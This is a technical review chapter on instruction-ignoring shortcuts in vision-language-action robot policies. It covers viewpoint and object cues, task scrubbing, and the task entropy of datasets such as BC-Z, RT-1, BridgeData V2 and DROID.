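If fragmentation alone explained the shortcut, all policies trained on the same recordings should take it. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues tested this in *When Listening Becomes Easier* (October 2026). They reran the viewpoint experiment with two Spatial tasks, each recorded from its own camera angle, and tried three different gaps between the angles. Their shortcut rate is the share of swapped trials in which the gripper first closes nearer to the place the camera angle suggests than to the requested one.

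At the largest gap, π0 took the shortcut in 99% of swapped trials and π0.5 in 100%. SmolVLA, a much smaller policy, never did. To find out why, the researchers built variants of SmolVLA with different vision-language models. The variant with PaliGemma, which π0 also uses, was the most prone to the shortcut. Qwen2.5-VL has the best average benchmark results of the vision-language models they compared, but the variant built on it also had a high shortcut rate and a low success rate.

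Another variant, SmolVLA-VLM, keeps the original vision-language model but starts with an untrained action expert, so it lacks SmolVLA's pretraining on robot data. Its shortcut rate averaged 17% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 28 points, which suggests that one run learned the shortcut and two did not. The two models differed more in a second experiment on RoboTwin, where the background colour revealed the task and SmolVLA-VLM always followed it, while SmolVLA never did.

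Earlier training on robot actions therefore seems to matter a lot. *APT* (2026) makes the same argument as Xu and colleagues for a drift toward the vision-only policy, and links the drift to an action expert that starts untrained. But earlier training is not enough by itself, because π0 and π0.5 both had it on a large scale and still took the shortcut almost every time.

A model can also avoid the shortcut without following the instruction. SmolVLA completed only 10% of the swapped trials on LIBERO and 5% on RoboTwin. In most of the remaining trials, it did neither the task it was given nor the one the scene suggested.

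### Detecting the shortcut inside the network

Gerigk and colleagues looked for a way to predict the shortcut without running the robot. They fed a trained policy the first image of each recording and noted the internal features from which it computes the action. Averaging these for each of the two familiar pairings of task and viewpoint gives two reference points. They then swapped the instructions and measured where the new features fell. One reference point now shares the instruction with the swapped pair and the other shares the viewpoint. If d(task) and d(cue) are the distances to these two points and D is the distance between the points, then

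action margin = [d(task) − d(cue)] / D.

The margin is −1 if the features coincide with the requested task's reference point and +1 if they coincide with the viewpoint's reference point. Across seven models and three camera gaps, the ranking by action margin closely matched the ranking by shortcut rate (Kendall correlation 0.83, where 1 means identical rankings). Researchers must know which visual cue to swap, so they can use the measure to confirm a suspected shortcut but not to discover an unknown one.

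The researchers also cut off the action features from the image or the instruction at one layer at a time and recomputed the margin. In all three models they tested this way, the image pushed the features toward the viewpoint's task in the early layers. The instruction pulled them back in later layers in SmolVLA, but in models prone to the shortcut this effect was weak or in the wrong direction.

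### Task scrubbing

Based on these findings, Gerigk and colleagues designed a training method called task scrubbing. They train a small classifier to identify the task from the policy's visual features, but reverse the sign of its gradient before it reaches the visual part of the network, which therefore learns to make the classifier fail. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had used the same kind of adversary in visual question answering, with the question in place of the image.

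After training, a new linear classifier could still identify the task from the visual features, so scrubbing doesn't delete the information. Gerigk and colleagues think the method works because the adversary keeps changing how those features represent the task, while the instruction remains stable and so becomes easier to learn from.

The table shows LIBERO results at the largest camera gap, before and after scrubbing, averaged over three training runs. SmolVLA-V1 uses an older vision-language model than SmolVLA.

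| Policy | Shortcut rate | Success on swapped pairs | Success on familiar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% → 0% | 10% → 73% | 62% → 74% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 45% → 0% | 4% → 64% | 37% → 66% |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 17% → 0% | 4% → 64% | 34% → 66% |
| MiniVLA | 100% → 0% | 0% → 26% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

For π0.5, scrubbing worked in two of the three runs, but in the third the model still took the shortcut about 90% of the time. On RoboTwin, scrubbing eliminated the shortcut in every model tested except π0.5, where the rate fell from 100% to 39%. It also lowered success on familiar pairs there, from 97% to 57% for π0.5 and from 95% to 50% for SmolVLA-VLM.

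Gerigk and colleagues chose the adversary's strength separately for each model and set-up. In a single training run, they looked for the value that best reduced the shortcut and raised success on the swapped pairs, but they also used those pairs as the test. VQA researchers had made the same mistake of tuning on the test data with VQA-CP. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to set the strength from familiar pairs alone.

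This objection applies less to the real-robot experiment, because it reused the strengths chosen on LIBERO. A two-armed robot had to put a cup on the left or the right, and in training the colour of the cup and a blue towel in the background both revealed the correct side. On the swapped pairs, SmolVLA-V1 followed these cues in every trial and SmolVLA in 27.5%. After scrubbing, neither model followed them, and SmolVLA-V1 succeeded in 100% of trials and SmolVLA in 92.5%. These figures come from one trained network per condition. All the experiments involved only two tasks, and the method needs a task label for every demonstration, so its value for a collection like OXE is unknown.

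Penalising the policy for attending to the image, a simpler remedy, worked less well. It removed the shortcut from SmolVLA-V1 and raised SmolVLA's success on swapped pairs to 67%, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of swapped trials and π0.5 in 79%.

### When the instruction is the shortcut

Giving the instruction more influence helps only if the policy uses it to find the object in the current image. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes policies that use it to recall a location instead. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested six VLA policies on LIBERO's Object suite by asking for a different object in a familiar scene. SmolVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA went to the location for the scene's original task. π0, its variant π0-FAST and, in most trials, π0.5 went to where the requested object had been during training, even though it was now somewhere else.

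This reverses the result of Gerigk and colleagues' viewpoint experiment, in which π0 followed the scene and SmolVLA did not. Results can differ even for the same policy on the same suite, since Jiang and colleagues had found that π0.5 went for the scene's original object in 86.5% of their trials. A policy's susceptibility to a shortcut therefore depends on the test as well as on the training data and the model.

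Zhang and colleagues then moved the requested object, kept the usual instruction, and blocked each of two routes through which the instruction influences actions in π0.5. With neither route blocked, the policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route from the instruction to the image features reduced this number to 0, while blocking the direct route to the action features raised it to 64. The instruction helped the policy locate the object through the image features, but the direct route also pulled the arm toward the remembered place. Strengthening the first effect and removing the second, without retraining, raised the success rate on a benchmark with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%.

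## BC-Z and RT-1: templated commands and untrained verb–object combinations

BC-Z and RT-1 are Google datasets of real-robot demonstrations with written commands. For both, researchers listed the tasks in advance. Most tasks combined a verb with one or more objects, as in "place sponge in red bowl", and software or a random draw decided which task an operator performed next. This kept operators from always doing the same task in the same scene. But neither list covers every combination of verb and object. If the only thing the robot does with a banana is pick it up, the word "banana" is enough to identify the task.

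### Tasks drawn from a list

*BC-Z* (Jang, Irpan and colleagues, 2022) describes 25,877 demonstrations of 100 tasks, which seven operators recorded on 12 robots over five months. In 11,108 demonstrations, the operator steered the robot throughout. In the other 14,769, a partly trained policy controlled the robot, and the operator took over when the policy was about to fail. Each robot stood in one of up to four locations, at a table with 6 to 15 household objects.

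The tasks form two families with separate sets of objects. One has 21 tasks with a wide range of movements, such as knocking a bottle over or dragging a pepper. The other has 79 tasks, of which 60 are about placing, 15 about wiping and four about stacking. Each of the 100 tasks has only one command. Some commands, such as "place brush in table surface", show how mechanically the researchers filled in the pattern.

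Jang and colleagues drew each task at random because operators who chose their own tasks favoured whatever was easy in the current arrangement, which made the task depend on the starting scene. The operators usually left the objects where the previous demonstration had put them, so they demonstrated a series of different tasks at the same table. The paper doesn't state how many tasks they demonstrated with each arrangement. If all the tasks in a family were possible and equally likely, the scene entropy would be log₂ 21, or 4.4 bits, for the smaller family and log₂ 79, or 6.3 bits, for the larger. The true values are lower because some tables lacked some of the objects.

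The objects on the table still revealed the family. Jang and colleagues saw the effect in a separate network that encoded videos of people doing the tasks. When they trained it without the written commands, its encodings collapsed into two main clusters, one for each family. They also report that adding random noise to the encoded command was critical to making the robot policy use the command instead of accidental patterns in the image. They give no figures for this, and it isn't obvious why a less precise command would make a network rely on it more.

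*RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger dataset than BC-Z's, with about 130,000 demonstrations of 744 instructions, recorded with 13 robots over 17 months in mock-ups of an office kitchen. Software chose an instruction and a scene arrangement for each demonstration, and the robot relayed both to the operator.

| Pattern | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Move [object] near [object] | 337 |
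| Pick [object] from [container] and place on counter | 162 |
| Pick [object] | 130 |
| Place [object] into [container] | 84 |
| Place [object] upright | 8 |
| Knock [object] over | 8 |
| Open or close [drawer] | 6 |
| Others, such as pulling a napkin out of a dispenser | 9 |

Brohan and colleagues don't give the number of tasks per scene either, but the training scenes contained up to four objects besides those in the instruction. With five objects on the counter, "pick" and "move" alone allow up to 5 + 5 × 4 = 25 tasks, if the list includes them all.

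### When the object gives away the verb

A dataset of this kind can be drawn as a grid, with a row for each object, a column for each verb and a filled cell for each combination that operators recorded. The table shows part of BC-Z's grid. "Test" marks combinations used only in testing, and a dash marks those used in neither training nor testing.

| Object the robot handles | Place | Wipe with | Pick up | Push | Drag | Knock over |
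|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grapes | trained | – | test | – | test | – |
| Banana | trained | test | – | – | – | – |
| Towel | trained | trained | test | – | – | – |
| Pepper | trained | – | test | – | trained | – |
| Eraser | trained | trained | – | trained | – | trained |
| Bottle | trained | – | test | – | – | trained |
| Ceramic bowl | – | – | trained | trained | trained | – |
| Red bowl | – | – | test | test | – | – |

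Some of the empty cells are unavoidable, since nobody can knock over a towel. Others are a matter of choice.

For a task that consists of a verb V and an object O, the scene entropy splits into two parts:

H(T|S) = H(O|S) + H(V|O,S).

The first part is the uncertainty about which object to handle, and the second is about what to do with it. Suppose that a banana, a can and a sponge are on the counter and that each is equally often the target. If each has only one verb in the training data, the scene entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, all of it in the first part. A policy that uses only the noun can then succeed every time, while a vision-only policy can succeed in at most a third of trials. A comparison with the vision-only policy would therefore suggest that the instruction is needed, even though the noun alone is enough. If operators had recorded four verbs equally often with each object,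 the entropy would be 3.6 bits, and a policy that used only the noun would succeed in at most 25% of trials.

RT-1's public release has gaps of this kind. For example, the robot picks up bananas but never moves them. Wanna and colleagues also found that "knock" occurs mostly with cans, although the robot could just as well knock over an upright sponge. So if there is only one can on the counter, "knock" alone is usually enough to identify the target.

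The gaps result from how the list grew. Brohan and colleagues began with objects that they used for most skills, then added many more for "pick" alone, so that the robot would learn to grasp varied things. They defined "knock" only for elongated objects. There are 337 "move" instructions, close to the 342 ordered pairs that 19 objects allow (19 × 18), and the "move" instructions in their test list include 19 objects. If nearly all of the "move" instructions in training used those same objects, more than 100 of the 130 "pick" objects had no "move" instruction. The banana would then be one of many such cases. Most are probably missing from the public release, whose 49 words are too few to name 130 objects.

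The demonstrations are also spread unevenly across the verb–object combinations in the dataset. When Brohan and colleagues removed the quarter of the tasks with the fewest demonstrations, 97% of the data remained. Those 186 tasks therefore averaged about 20 demonstrations each, compared with about 225 for the rest.

### BC-Z's held-out tasks

Jang and colleagues tested the policy on commands for combinations that had no demonstrations. They mention 29 of these held-out tasks but list results for 28. In the larger task family, operators had recorded 60 of the 63 possible combinations of nine objects and seven destinations for "place", and 15 of the 16 combinations of four tools and four surfaces for "wipe". The four missing combinations are among the 28 tasks. Most of the other 24 combine elements of the two families, for example by asking for grapes in the ceramic bowl.

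Each test included either one irrelevant object or four to five. The published standard deviations imply ten trials for most tasks tested with one irrelevant object and twenty for most tasks tested with four or five. The table gives the average success rate for each type of task.

| Held-out tasks | Number | One irrelevant object | Four to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated gaps in the larger family | 4 | 60% | 48% |
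| Other placing tasks | 11 | 36% | 36% |
| Picking up | 6 | 43% | 38% |
| Pushing | 3 | 47% | 18% |
| Wiping | 3 | 10% | 3% |
| Dragging | 1 | 0% | 14% |
| All | 28 | 38% | 32% |

The 44% average success rate in the paper's abstract covers 24 tasks and excludes those on which the policy never succeeded. With four to five irrelevant objects in the scene, the policy succeeded at least once on only 20 tasks.

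For comparison, Jang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of the four isolated gaps, with more than 300 demonstrations per task, and none ever succeeded. Each policy had only one task to learn and needed no command, so the failures show how hard the movements are to learn from a few hundred varied demonstrations. The shared policy evidently benefited from training on other tasks. A vision-only version of it would have shown how well the task could be inferred from the scene alone, but the paper doesn't include one.

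On the 21 tasks of the smaller family, all used in training, the policy succeeded in 40% of trials with written commands and in 42% with a code that only numbered the tasks. Jang and colleagues conclude that control of the arm limits performance on new tasks more than the encoding of the command does. The comparison supports this only for trained commands, because an untrained task has no number. Their description of the failures is more direct evidence, since the robot usually moved toward the right objects and then made a small error at the end, such as not closing the gripper or narrowly missing the target.

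A policy can pass many of the tests without using the verb. In training, grapes, bananas, apples and forks occurred only with "place", so a policy can carry out "place grapes in red bowl" from the two nouns alone. "Pick up grapes" is also only partly new, because every placing demonstration begins with picking something up. A policy that treated the command as a trained placing task would still lift the grapes.

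The clearest tests of whether the policy follows the verb are commands where the object's usual verb would lead to a different movement, and the policy did badly on these. With four to five irrelevant objects in the scene, it succeeded in 14% of trials at dragging grapes and 10% at wiping the table with a banana. However, it may have been bad at the movements themselves, because it succeeded in only 33% of trials at dragging a pepper and 18% at wiping the table with a white sponge, both of which it had trained on.

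### RT-1's unseen instructions

Brohan and colleagues also held out verb–object combinations whose verbs and objects appeared in other training commands. They compared RT-1's network with three others trained on the same data: the network from BC-Z, a larger version of it, and a small version of Gato, a general-purpose model from DeepMind.

| Network | Trained instructions | Unseen instructions |
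|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 97% | 76% |
| Gato | 65% | 52% |
| BC-Z, larger version | 56% | 43% |
| BC-Z | 72% | 19% |

The main text gives the number of unseen instructions as 21, while an appendix lists 53. All the reported rates are consistent with 21 trials per network, which would mean 16 successes for RT-1, 11 for Gato and 4 for BC-Z. The difference between RT-1 and Gato could easily be due to chance, but the gap between RT-1 and BC-Z is much harder to explain that way.

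RT-1 must have used the instructions to some extent. The researchers arranged the scenes as in training, where several objects could be on the counter, so a policy that ignored the instruction would have been very unlikely to choose the right object and destination in as many as three quarters of the trials.

But the combinations are close to trained ones. Of the 53 listed instructions, 30 have the form "move [object] near [object]" and differ from trained instructions only in which two objects they pair. Five are "pick" instructions for objects such as the sponge, which the robot also had to grasp when moving them. "Knock orange can over" needs a movement the robot may never have made with that can, but it had practised the movement on other cans of nearly the same shape. Bananas don't appear in the list. Most of the tests therefore concern gaps in well-filled parts of the grid and don't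 show what happens with an object that has only one trained verb.

Brohan and colleagues also varied the training data. The table gives success rates for RT-1's network.

| Training data | Trained instructions | Unseen instructions | All generalisation tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 76% | 73% |
| 75% of the tasks, 97% of the data | 86% | 67% | 54% |
| All tasks, 51% of the data | 71% | 52% | 50% |
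| All tasks, 37% of the data | 55% | 57% | 46% |
| All tasks, 22% of the data | 59% | 14% | 29% |

The last column also covers tests with extra objects and new backgrounds. Brohan and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than quantity, because removing a quarter of the tasks hurt generalisation about as much as removing half of the data. The evidence is weaker for unseen instructions alone, where removing the tasks led to about two fewer successes out of 21 and halving the data led to about five fewer. But the removed tasks accounted for only 3% of the data, so each of their demonstrations may have helped much more than one from a common task.

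Knowledge from outside the dataset also seems to help with new combinations. Without pretraining on ImageNet photographs, RT-1's success rate fell from 97% to 84% on trained instructions and from 76% to 43% on unseen ones.

### Objects that the robot had only picked up

Another experiment by Brohan and colleagues is closer to the case of the banana. They added 518,000 simulated recordings of the robot picking up objects it had never handled in the real world. They then asked the real robot to pick up these objects or move them near something else. No recording, real or simulated, showed the robot moving these objects near something else.

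| Test on the real robot | Real data only | Real and simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Real objects, trained instructions | 92% | 90% |
| Simulated objects, "pick" | 23% | 87% |
| Simulated objects, "move" | 7% | 33% |

Learning to pick up an object improved the robot's ability to move it, but left a gap of 54 points between the two verbs. Moving an object is harder than picking it up because the robot must also find the destination. This probably doesn't explain most of the gap, since the robot succeeded in about 90% of the tests with real objects, which included both verbs. The paper doesn't report what went wrong in the failed trials. If the robot lifted the object and stopped, it was choosing the action based on the noun and ignoring the verb. The cause was different if it dropped the object or carried it to the wrong place.

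### Which combinations to record

Recording every combination soon becomes impractical, because N properties with k values each give k^N combinations. Operators can cover every individual value with about k × N changes to the scene. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, compared ways of choosing which combinations to record. "Diagonal" changes every property at each step and never reuses a value. "L" starts from a base combination and changes one property at a time, returning to the base after each change. "Stair" also changes one property at a time but continues from the latest combination.

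Gao and colleagues applied these patterns to the surroundings rather than to verbs and objects. A real robot always had the same task, putting a fork in a container. Five properties had four values each, giving 1,024 combinations: the type of fork, its position, the type of container, the height of the table and the table's surface. Operators recorded ten demonstrations for each of 16 combinations. The researchers then tested combinations in which two properties differed from the base, although each value had occurred separately in the "L" recordings.

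| Training data | Success on new pairs |
|---|---|
| "L" recordings plus BridgeData V2 | 59 of 90 |
| "L" recordings only | 28 of 90 |
| No variation, plus BridgeData V2 | 22 of 90 |

Good results required both the variation and the earlier dataset, BridgeData V2. In two new kitchens, where several properties changed together, policies that also used BridgeData V2 succeeded in 31 of 40 trials with "Stair", 24 with "L" and only 1 with no variation. In simulation with five varying properties, "Stair" was the only pattern that clearly outperformed random choice.

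New pairings were most difficult when both properties affect the required movement. The policy trained on "L" and BridgeData V2 succeeded in 8 of 9 trials with a new pairing of fork type and table surface, but in 2 of 9 with a new pairing of fork position and table height. A fork in a new place on a higher table requires a grasp that does not occur in the recordings.

The policies received the desired end state instead of a written command, so the experiment doesn't test whether they can recombine words. The table shows how the same patterns, applied to four verbs and four objects, would affect the instruction if each filled cell had the same number of demonstrations.

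| Pattern | Filled cells, out of 16 | Objects with only one verb | Highest training success from reading only the noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| L | 7 | 3 | 57% |
| Stair | 7 | 1 | 57% |
| Complete | 16 | 0 | 25% |

"L" and "Stair" need the same number of cells and give the same ceiling for a policy that uses only the noun. But under "L" the verb is uncertain for only one object, so a network could learn to use the verb for that object and ignore it for the other three. "Stair" makes the verb necessary for three of the four objects. This difference would favour "Stair" for language, but none of these studies tested the comparison with verbs and objects. RT-1's list resembles "L", with "pick" covering many objects and the other verbs concentrated on a smaller set.

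The proportion of filled cells doesn't reliably predict success. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), in which a robot learns by exploring rather than from demonstrations, always trained on a third of the possible combinations of verb, adjective and noun. With six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, the robot trained on 60 combinations and achieved 85.1% success on the rest. With four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns, it trained on 16, and success on the rest fell to 29%. Performance on the trained combinations was equally high in both cases. Apparently, a network is more likely to learn each word separately when the grid is larger, because memorising whole combinations becomes harder.

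### Current policies on unfamiliar combinations

Large-scale pretraining hasn't solved the problem. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests the smallest possible grid, with two objects in the scene and one skill trained on each. After 16 demonstrations of each pair, the researchers swapped the skills and ran six trials per combination. π0.5 and OTTER, another VLA policy, handled the trained pairs well. On the swapped pairs, they mostly repeated the skill they had learned for that object. For example, when told to rotate a banana by 90 degrees, they moved it back by five centimetres, as in training.

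This is the "Diagonal" pattern, in which the verb and the noun each identify the task perfectly. The policies found the right object, so they must have used the instruction, but the object then determined the skill. A vision-only baseline wouldn't detect this failure, because both objects are in view and the image doesn't show which one the robot should handle.

Training on more of the possible combinations doesn't always help. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) varied where each object stood instead of what the robot did with it. In training, each object appeared in three of five regions, and every region was used for at least one object. SmolVLA succeeded in 44% of trials with trained object–region pairings and in none with untrained ones. It always reached the target in trained pairings but did not do so reliably in untrained ones. Although training covered 60% of the pairings,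 SmolVLA had still learned where each object usually was rather than how to find it. The positions within each region varied only slightly, which probably made them easy to memorise.

Even when demonstrations pair an object with two verbs, the object and destination together can still determine the verb. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) uses five tasks in a real-robot test, with 50 demonstrations of each. The robot puts a tennis ball in a basket and pushes it toward a cake stand, puts a medicine bottle on the cake stand and pushes it toward the basket, and puts a box of biscuits on a plate. The ball and the basket each appear with both verbs, but they appear together only with "put". A policy could therefore learn the five tasks as fixed combinations of object and destination, then fail when asked to push the ball toward the basket.

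It is often unclear whether such a failure comes from misunderstanding the instruction or from clumsy movement, as with BC-Z's wiping tasks. *One Word, Different Action* (2026), a real-robot benchmark, therefore tests the parts of an instruction separately. It counts a combined task toward its main score only if the policy has already succeeded on each matching part alone, with the same set of objects to choose from. This makes failures in the score less likely to come from a missing basic ability. *MESA* (2026), a simulated benchmark with 7,000 single-arm demonstrations of 70 tasks, adds objects never seen in training to its test scenes so that the policy can't rely on a familiar arrangement to find the target.

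A new combination may change the scene and the movement as well as the sentence. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) separates the drop in performance into three sources: changes in how often individual parts of the instructions occur, in how those parts combine, and in the situations and actions that go with them. Better wording could help with recombining the parts, but it can't teach the robot a grasp it has never practised. This matches Gao and colleagues' results, where pairings that required new movements were the hardest.

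Another approach is to train on undemonstrated combinations of skills without recording new demonstrations. Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, keep the image from an existing demonstration and replace its instruction with one for an undemonstrated combination. Since there are no recorded actions for the new instruction, their method, CRAFT, takes its training signal from demonstrations of the required skill elsewhere in the data. They report higher success on undemonstrated combinations for three VLA policies on two simulated benchmarks, while success on demonstrated combinations remained high. The method still requires every skill in a new combination to have been part of some demonstration.

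## BridgeData and DROID: many scenes, with instructions written by crowd workers

Operators collected the BC-Z and RT-1 data in a few rooms, working from fixed lists of commands. BridgeData V2 and DROID cover many more places, and crowd workers described the recordings in their own words. Both projects asked operators to do various tasks in each place so that a policy could not infer the task from the scene. It is hard to tell how well this worked, because the published statistics count kitchens, verbs and recordings, but not the tasks operators did with each arrangement of objects.

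### How operators recorded the data

BridgeData V2 builds on an earlier dataset that Ebert, Yang and colleagues presented in *Bridge Data* (2021). They recorded it with a low-cost robot arm, mostly in children's play kitchens and sinks. The table compares the three collections.

| | BridgeData | BridgeData V2 | DROID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 7,200 | 50,365, plus 9,731 runs by a scripted policy | About 76,000 |
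| Places | 10 environments | 24 environments | 564 scenes in 52 buildings |
| Who chose the task | The researchers, from 71 predefined tasks | The operator, during recording | Software, at random from the operator's list |
| When cameras moved | Every 25 demonstrations at most sites | Every 50 demonstrations | When the software suggested it |
| When objects changed | Irrelevant objects moved at least every 5 demonstrations | Every 50 demonstrations | When the software suggested it |

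*BridgeData V2* (Walke, Black et al., 2023) dropped the predefined tasks so that a policy would need the instruction to know what to do. An operator might set up a toy kitchen with food, utensils and a drawer, then do anything feasible, such as opening the drawer or putting a utensil in the sink. Operators did not name the task or put the objects back between demonstrations. After 50 demonstrations, they swapped the objects and moved the cameras and the workspace.

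*DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch et al., 2024) describes a larger effort, in which 50 operators at 13 institutions used 18 identical robots on wheeled desks. At each new place, the operator entered every task that seemed possible there, choosing from suggestions or typing their own. Before each demonstration, the software picked one of these tasks at random, which kept operators from favouring easy tasks or nearby objects. It also occasionally suggested changes, such as nudging the robot's base, changing the lighting or adding an object. Operators typically recorded up to 100 demonstrations, or about 20 minutes of robot activity, before moving on.

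### Who wrote the instructions

The policies in the first BridgeData paper received a code number for each task instead of a sentence. Ebert and colleagues explain that the image sometimes doesn't determine the task, which suggests that in other cases it does. The version of BridgeData in OXE does have sentences, but it differs from the 2021 collection. TensorFlow lists 28,935 episodes, four times as many as the paper describes, so the text statistics that Wanna and colleagues reported for BRIDGE must include many later recordings. Some of these episodes may have no instruction.

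For BridgeData V2, crowd workers wrote the instructions after the recordings were complete. Walke and colleagues asked them to describe the task in each recording and to emphasise where any moved objects ended up. The paper doesn't specify whether the workers watched the whole video, how many sentences each recording received or how anyone checked them. According to the project page, every recording has an instruction.

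For DROID, up to three crowd workers independently wrote an instruction for each recording. Khazatsky and colleagues don't describe any check on these instructions, although they used GPT-4 to merge synonyms and misspellings when they counted the verbs. When they trained their own policies, only 40,000 of the successful demonstrations, slightly more than half, had instructions. A later release, Hugging Face's *DROID Annotations*, has three instructions for each of about 75,000 demonstrations, or 95% of the successful ones.

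Wanna and colleagues give examples that show how crowdsourced instructions differ from templated ones:

| RT-1 | BridgeData |
|---|---|
| "move sponge near orange can" | "pick the carrot and place it inside the stainless steel pot" |
| "move blue plastic bottle near sponge" | "pick the strawberry and put it into the stainless pot." |

The two RT-1 commands use the same pattern with different objects. The BridgeData annotators chose different verbs ("place" and "put"), different prepositions and different names for what may be the same pot, and one of them added a full stop. If it is the same pot, the two tasks differ only in whether the robot has to move a carrot or a strawberry.

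Three sentences per recording add more variety in wording, but the extra sentences are paraphrases, so they don't give the scene a second task.

### How many tasks share a scene

The answer depends on what counts as a scene. An environment is a place, such as a particular toy kitchen. A layout is one arrangement of objects in it, seen from one camera position. Because each layout belongs to one environment, knowing the layout can only reduce the uncertainty about the task:

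H(T|L) ≤ H(T|E),

where L is the layout and E the environment. Suppose that operators record eight equally common tasks in a kitchen but rearrange it for each one. The entropy is 3 bits given the kitchen and zero given the layout. A policy that recognises the layout then has no need for the instruction, although the kitchen has hosted eight tasks. If the operators had recorded all eight tasks in every layout, both figures would be 3 bits.

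The published totals give the following averages:

| Dataset | Unit | Number of units | Demonstrations per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeData | Environment | 10 | 720 |
| BridgeData | Position of kitchen and cameras | About 290 | 25 |
| BridgeData V2 | Environment | 24 | About 2,100 |
| BridgeData V2 | Set of objects | About 1,000 | 50 |
| DROID | Scene | 564 | About 135 |
| DROID | Scene ID | 2,080 | About 37 |

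BridgeData has 71 tasks in 10 environments, so each environment had at least seven tasks on average. If the tasks were equally common, evenly spread and each confined to one environment, H(T|E) would be log₂ 7.1, or about 2.8 bits. Some tasks occurred in several environments, which would raise the figure. But each task had at least 50 demonstrations and the kitchen was usually moved after 25, so operators could have recorded a single task in each position, which would make the entropy given the layout close to zero. The paper doesn't give the order of the recordings, so this entropy could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 3 bits. The irrelevant objects on the counter don't show that a layout had several tasks, because an object that is never the target in a layout doesn't add a task there.

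**BridgeData V2.** The best clue comes from Hugging Face's *BridgeV2*, a user's conversion of the demonstrations to another file format. It lists 50,418 episodes and 22,199 "tasks", which are apparently distinct sentences. At 50 demonstrations per set of objects, the episodes cover about 1,008 sets. If no sentence occurred with more than one set, there would be

22,199 / 1,008 ≈ 22

distinct sentences per set, on average. Sentences that recur with other sets can only push the average up, to a maximum of 50.

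This is a lower bound on the number of different sentences. All 22 could describe the same task, but several tasks per set of objects are much more likely, because operators were free to do anything feasible. If annotators worded each task in four different ways per set, 22 sentences would mean five or six tasks, or about 2.5 bits if the tasks were equally common. The bound is also approximate, because BridgeData V2 appears to include about 13,000 demonstrations from earlier projects, which may not have followed the rule of 50.

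If a DROID operator lists k tasks for a scene, all of them stay possible, and the software draws them with equal probability, then the scene entropy is log₂ k, or 2.3 bits for five tasks and 3.3 bits for ten. With ten tasks, 37 random draws would include nearly all of them. But Khazatsky and colleagues don't report how long the lists were, so the calculation gives only a range of possible entropies.

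DROID's scene records are also too coarse for a firm figure. The software created a new scene ID whenever an operator reported moving the robot or the external cameras. The researchers merged these 2,080 IDs into 564 scenes, because operators had sometimes reported changes wrongly or returned to an earlier place. Rearranging the objects or changing the tablecloth doesn't count as a new scene.

Projects also define scenes and tasks differently. For RH20T, another robot dataset, Khazatsky and colleagues count 7 scenes, while Walke and colleagues count 50 environments. For BridgeData V2, Walke and colleagues count 13 skills, Khazatsky and colleagues count 82 verbs, and the converted file lists 22,199 tasks. DROID's "86 tasks" are verbs, so picking up a cup and picking up a spoon count as one task.

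In BridgeData V2, objects stay where the previous demonstration left them, so the first image of a run rules out some tasks that were possible earlier, such as opening a drawer that is now already open. Even a complete list of tasks for each layout would therefore overstate the uncertainty about the task at the start of a run.

Still, because of how they were collected, BridgeData V2 and DROID are exceptions to Xu and colleagues' claim that the image nearly determines the instruction in most VLA datasets. Fifty demonstrations of various tasks with the same objects and cameras should contain many similar images with different instructions, at least before the robot has moved far.

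### Why more scenes don't help by themselves

These estimates depend on how operators worked, not on the number of scenes or the variety of the sentences. A dataset could match DROID's 76,000 demonstrations, 564 scenes, 86 verbs and three sentences per demonstration but have only one task in each scene, and a policy could then do every task without using the instructions. The visual diversity that Xing and colleagues measured for DROID wouldn't distinguish such a dataset from DROID either, because it depends only on the images.

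If every scene has one task, the scene entropy is zero whether there are ten scenes or ten thousand. If some scenes have several tasks, adding scenes with one task lowers the average. Guo and colleagues give a simple formula for datasets with equally many demonstrations of each task:

H(T|S) = Σ (K_s / K) log₂ K_s,

where K_s is the number of tasks in scene s and K is the total over all scenes. The table applies it to an invented dataset.

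| Scenes in the dataset | Scene entropy | Highest success of a vision-only policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 scenes with eight tasks each | 3 bits | 12.5% |
| 20 scenes with eight tasks each | 3 bits | 12.5% |
| 10 scenes with eight tasks each, 80 with one task each | 1.5 bits | 56% |

The 80 extra scenes could help a policy cope with unfamiliar kitchens. The number of ambiguous demonstrations stays the same, but half of the training data now comes from the extra scenes, where the instruction is always redundant.

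### What policies trained on BridgeData V2 do

Walke and colleagues compared policies given a sentence with policies given a goal image, a picture of the desired result. They ran ten trials per task and varied the positions of the target and other objects. The table shows their average results for three of the policies.

| Test tasks | Goal image, simple network | Sentence, simple network | Sentence, RT-1's network |
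|---|---|---|---|
| Eight trained tasks | 49% | 23% | 49% |
| Three tasks with familiar objects in new environments | 70% | 17% | 83% |
| Three tasks with new objects | 50% | 0% | 17% |

With RT-1's network, the policy given sentences did as well as the one given goal images on the trained tasks, and slightly better with familiar objects in new places. It put a spoon on a cloth in all ten trials in an environment it had never seen, so it had not just tied each task to a particular kitchen. With new objects, both policies given sentences did much worse than the one given goal images. Walke and colleagues attribute this to names that the training data never connected to an object. A goal image avoids the problem because it shows the object and where it should go.

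These results don't establish how closely the policies followed the instructions, because the researchers didn't report changing the instruction while keeping the scene fixed. RT-1's network also received larger images and a history of earlier ones, and it represented actions differently, all of which could have contributed to the large gap between the two language-conditioned policies.

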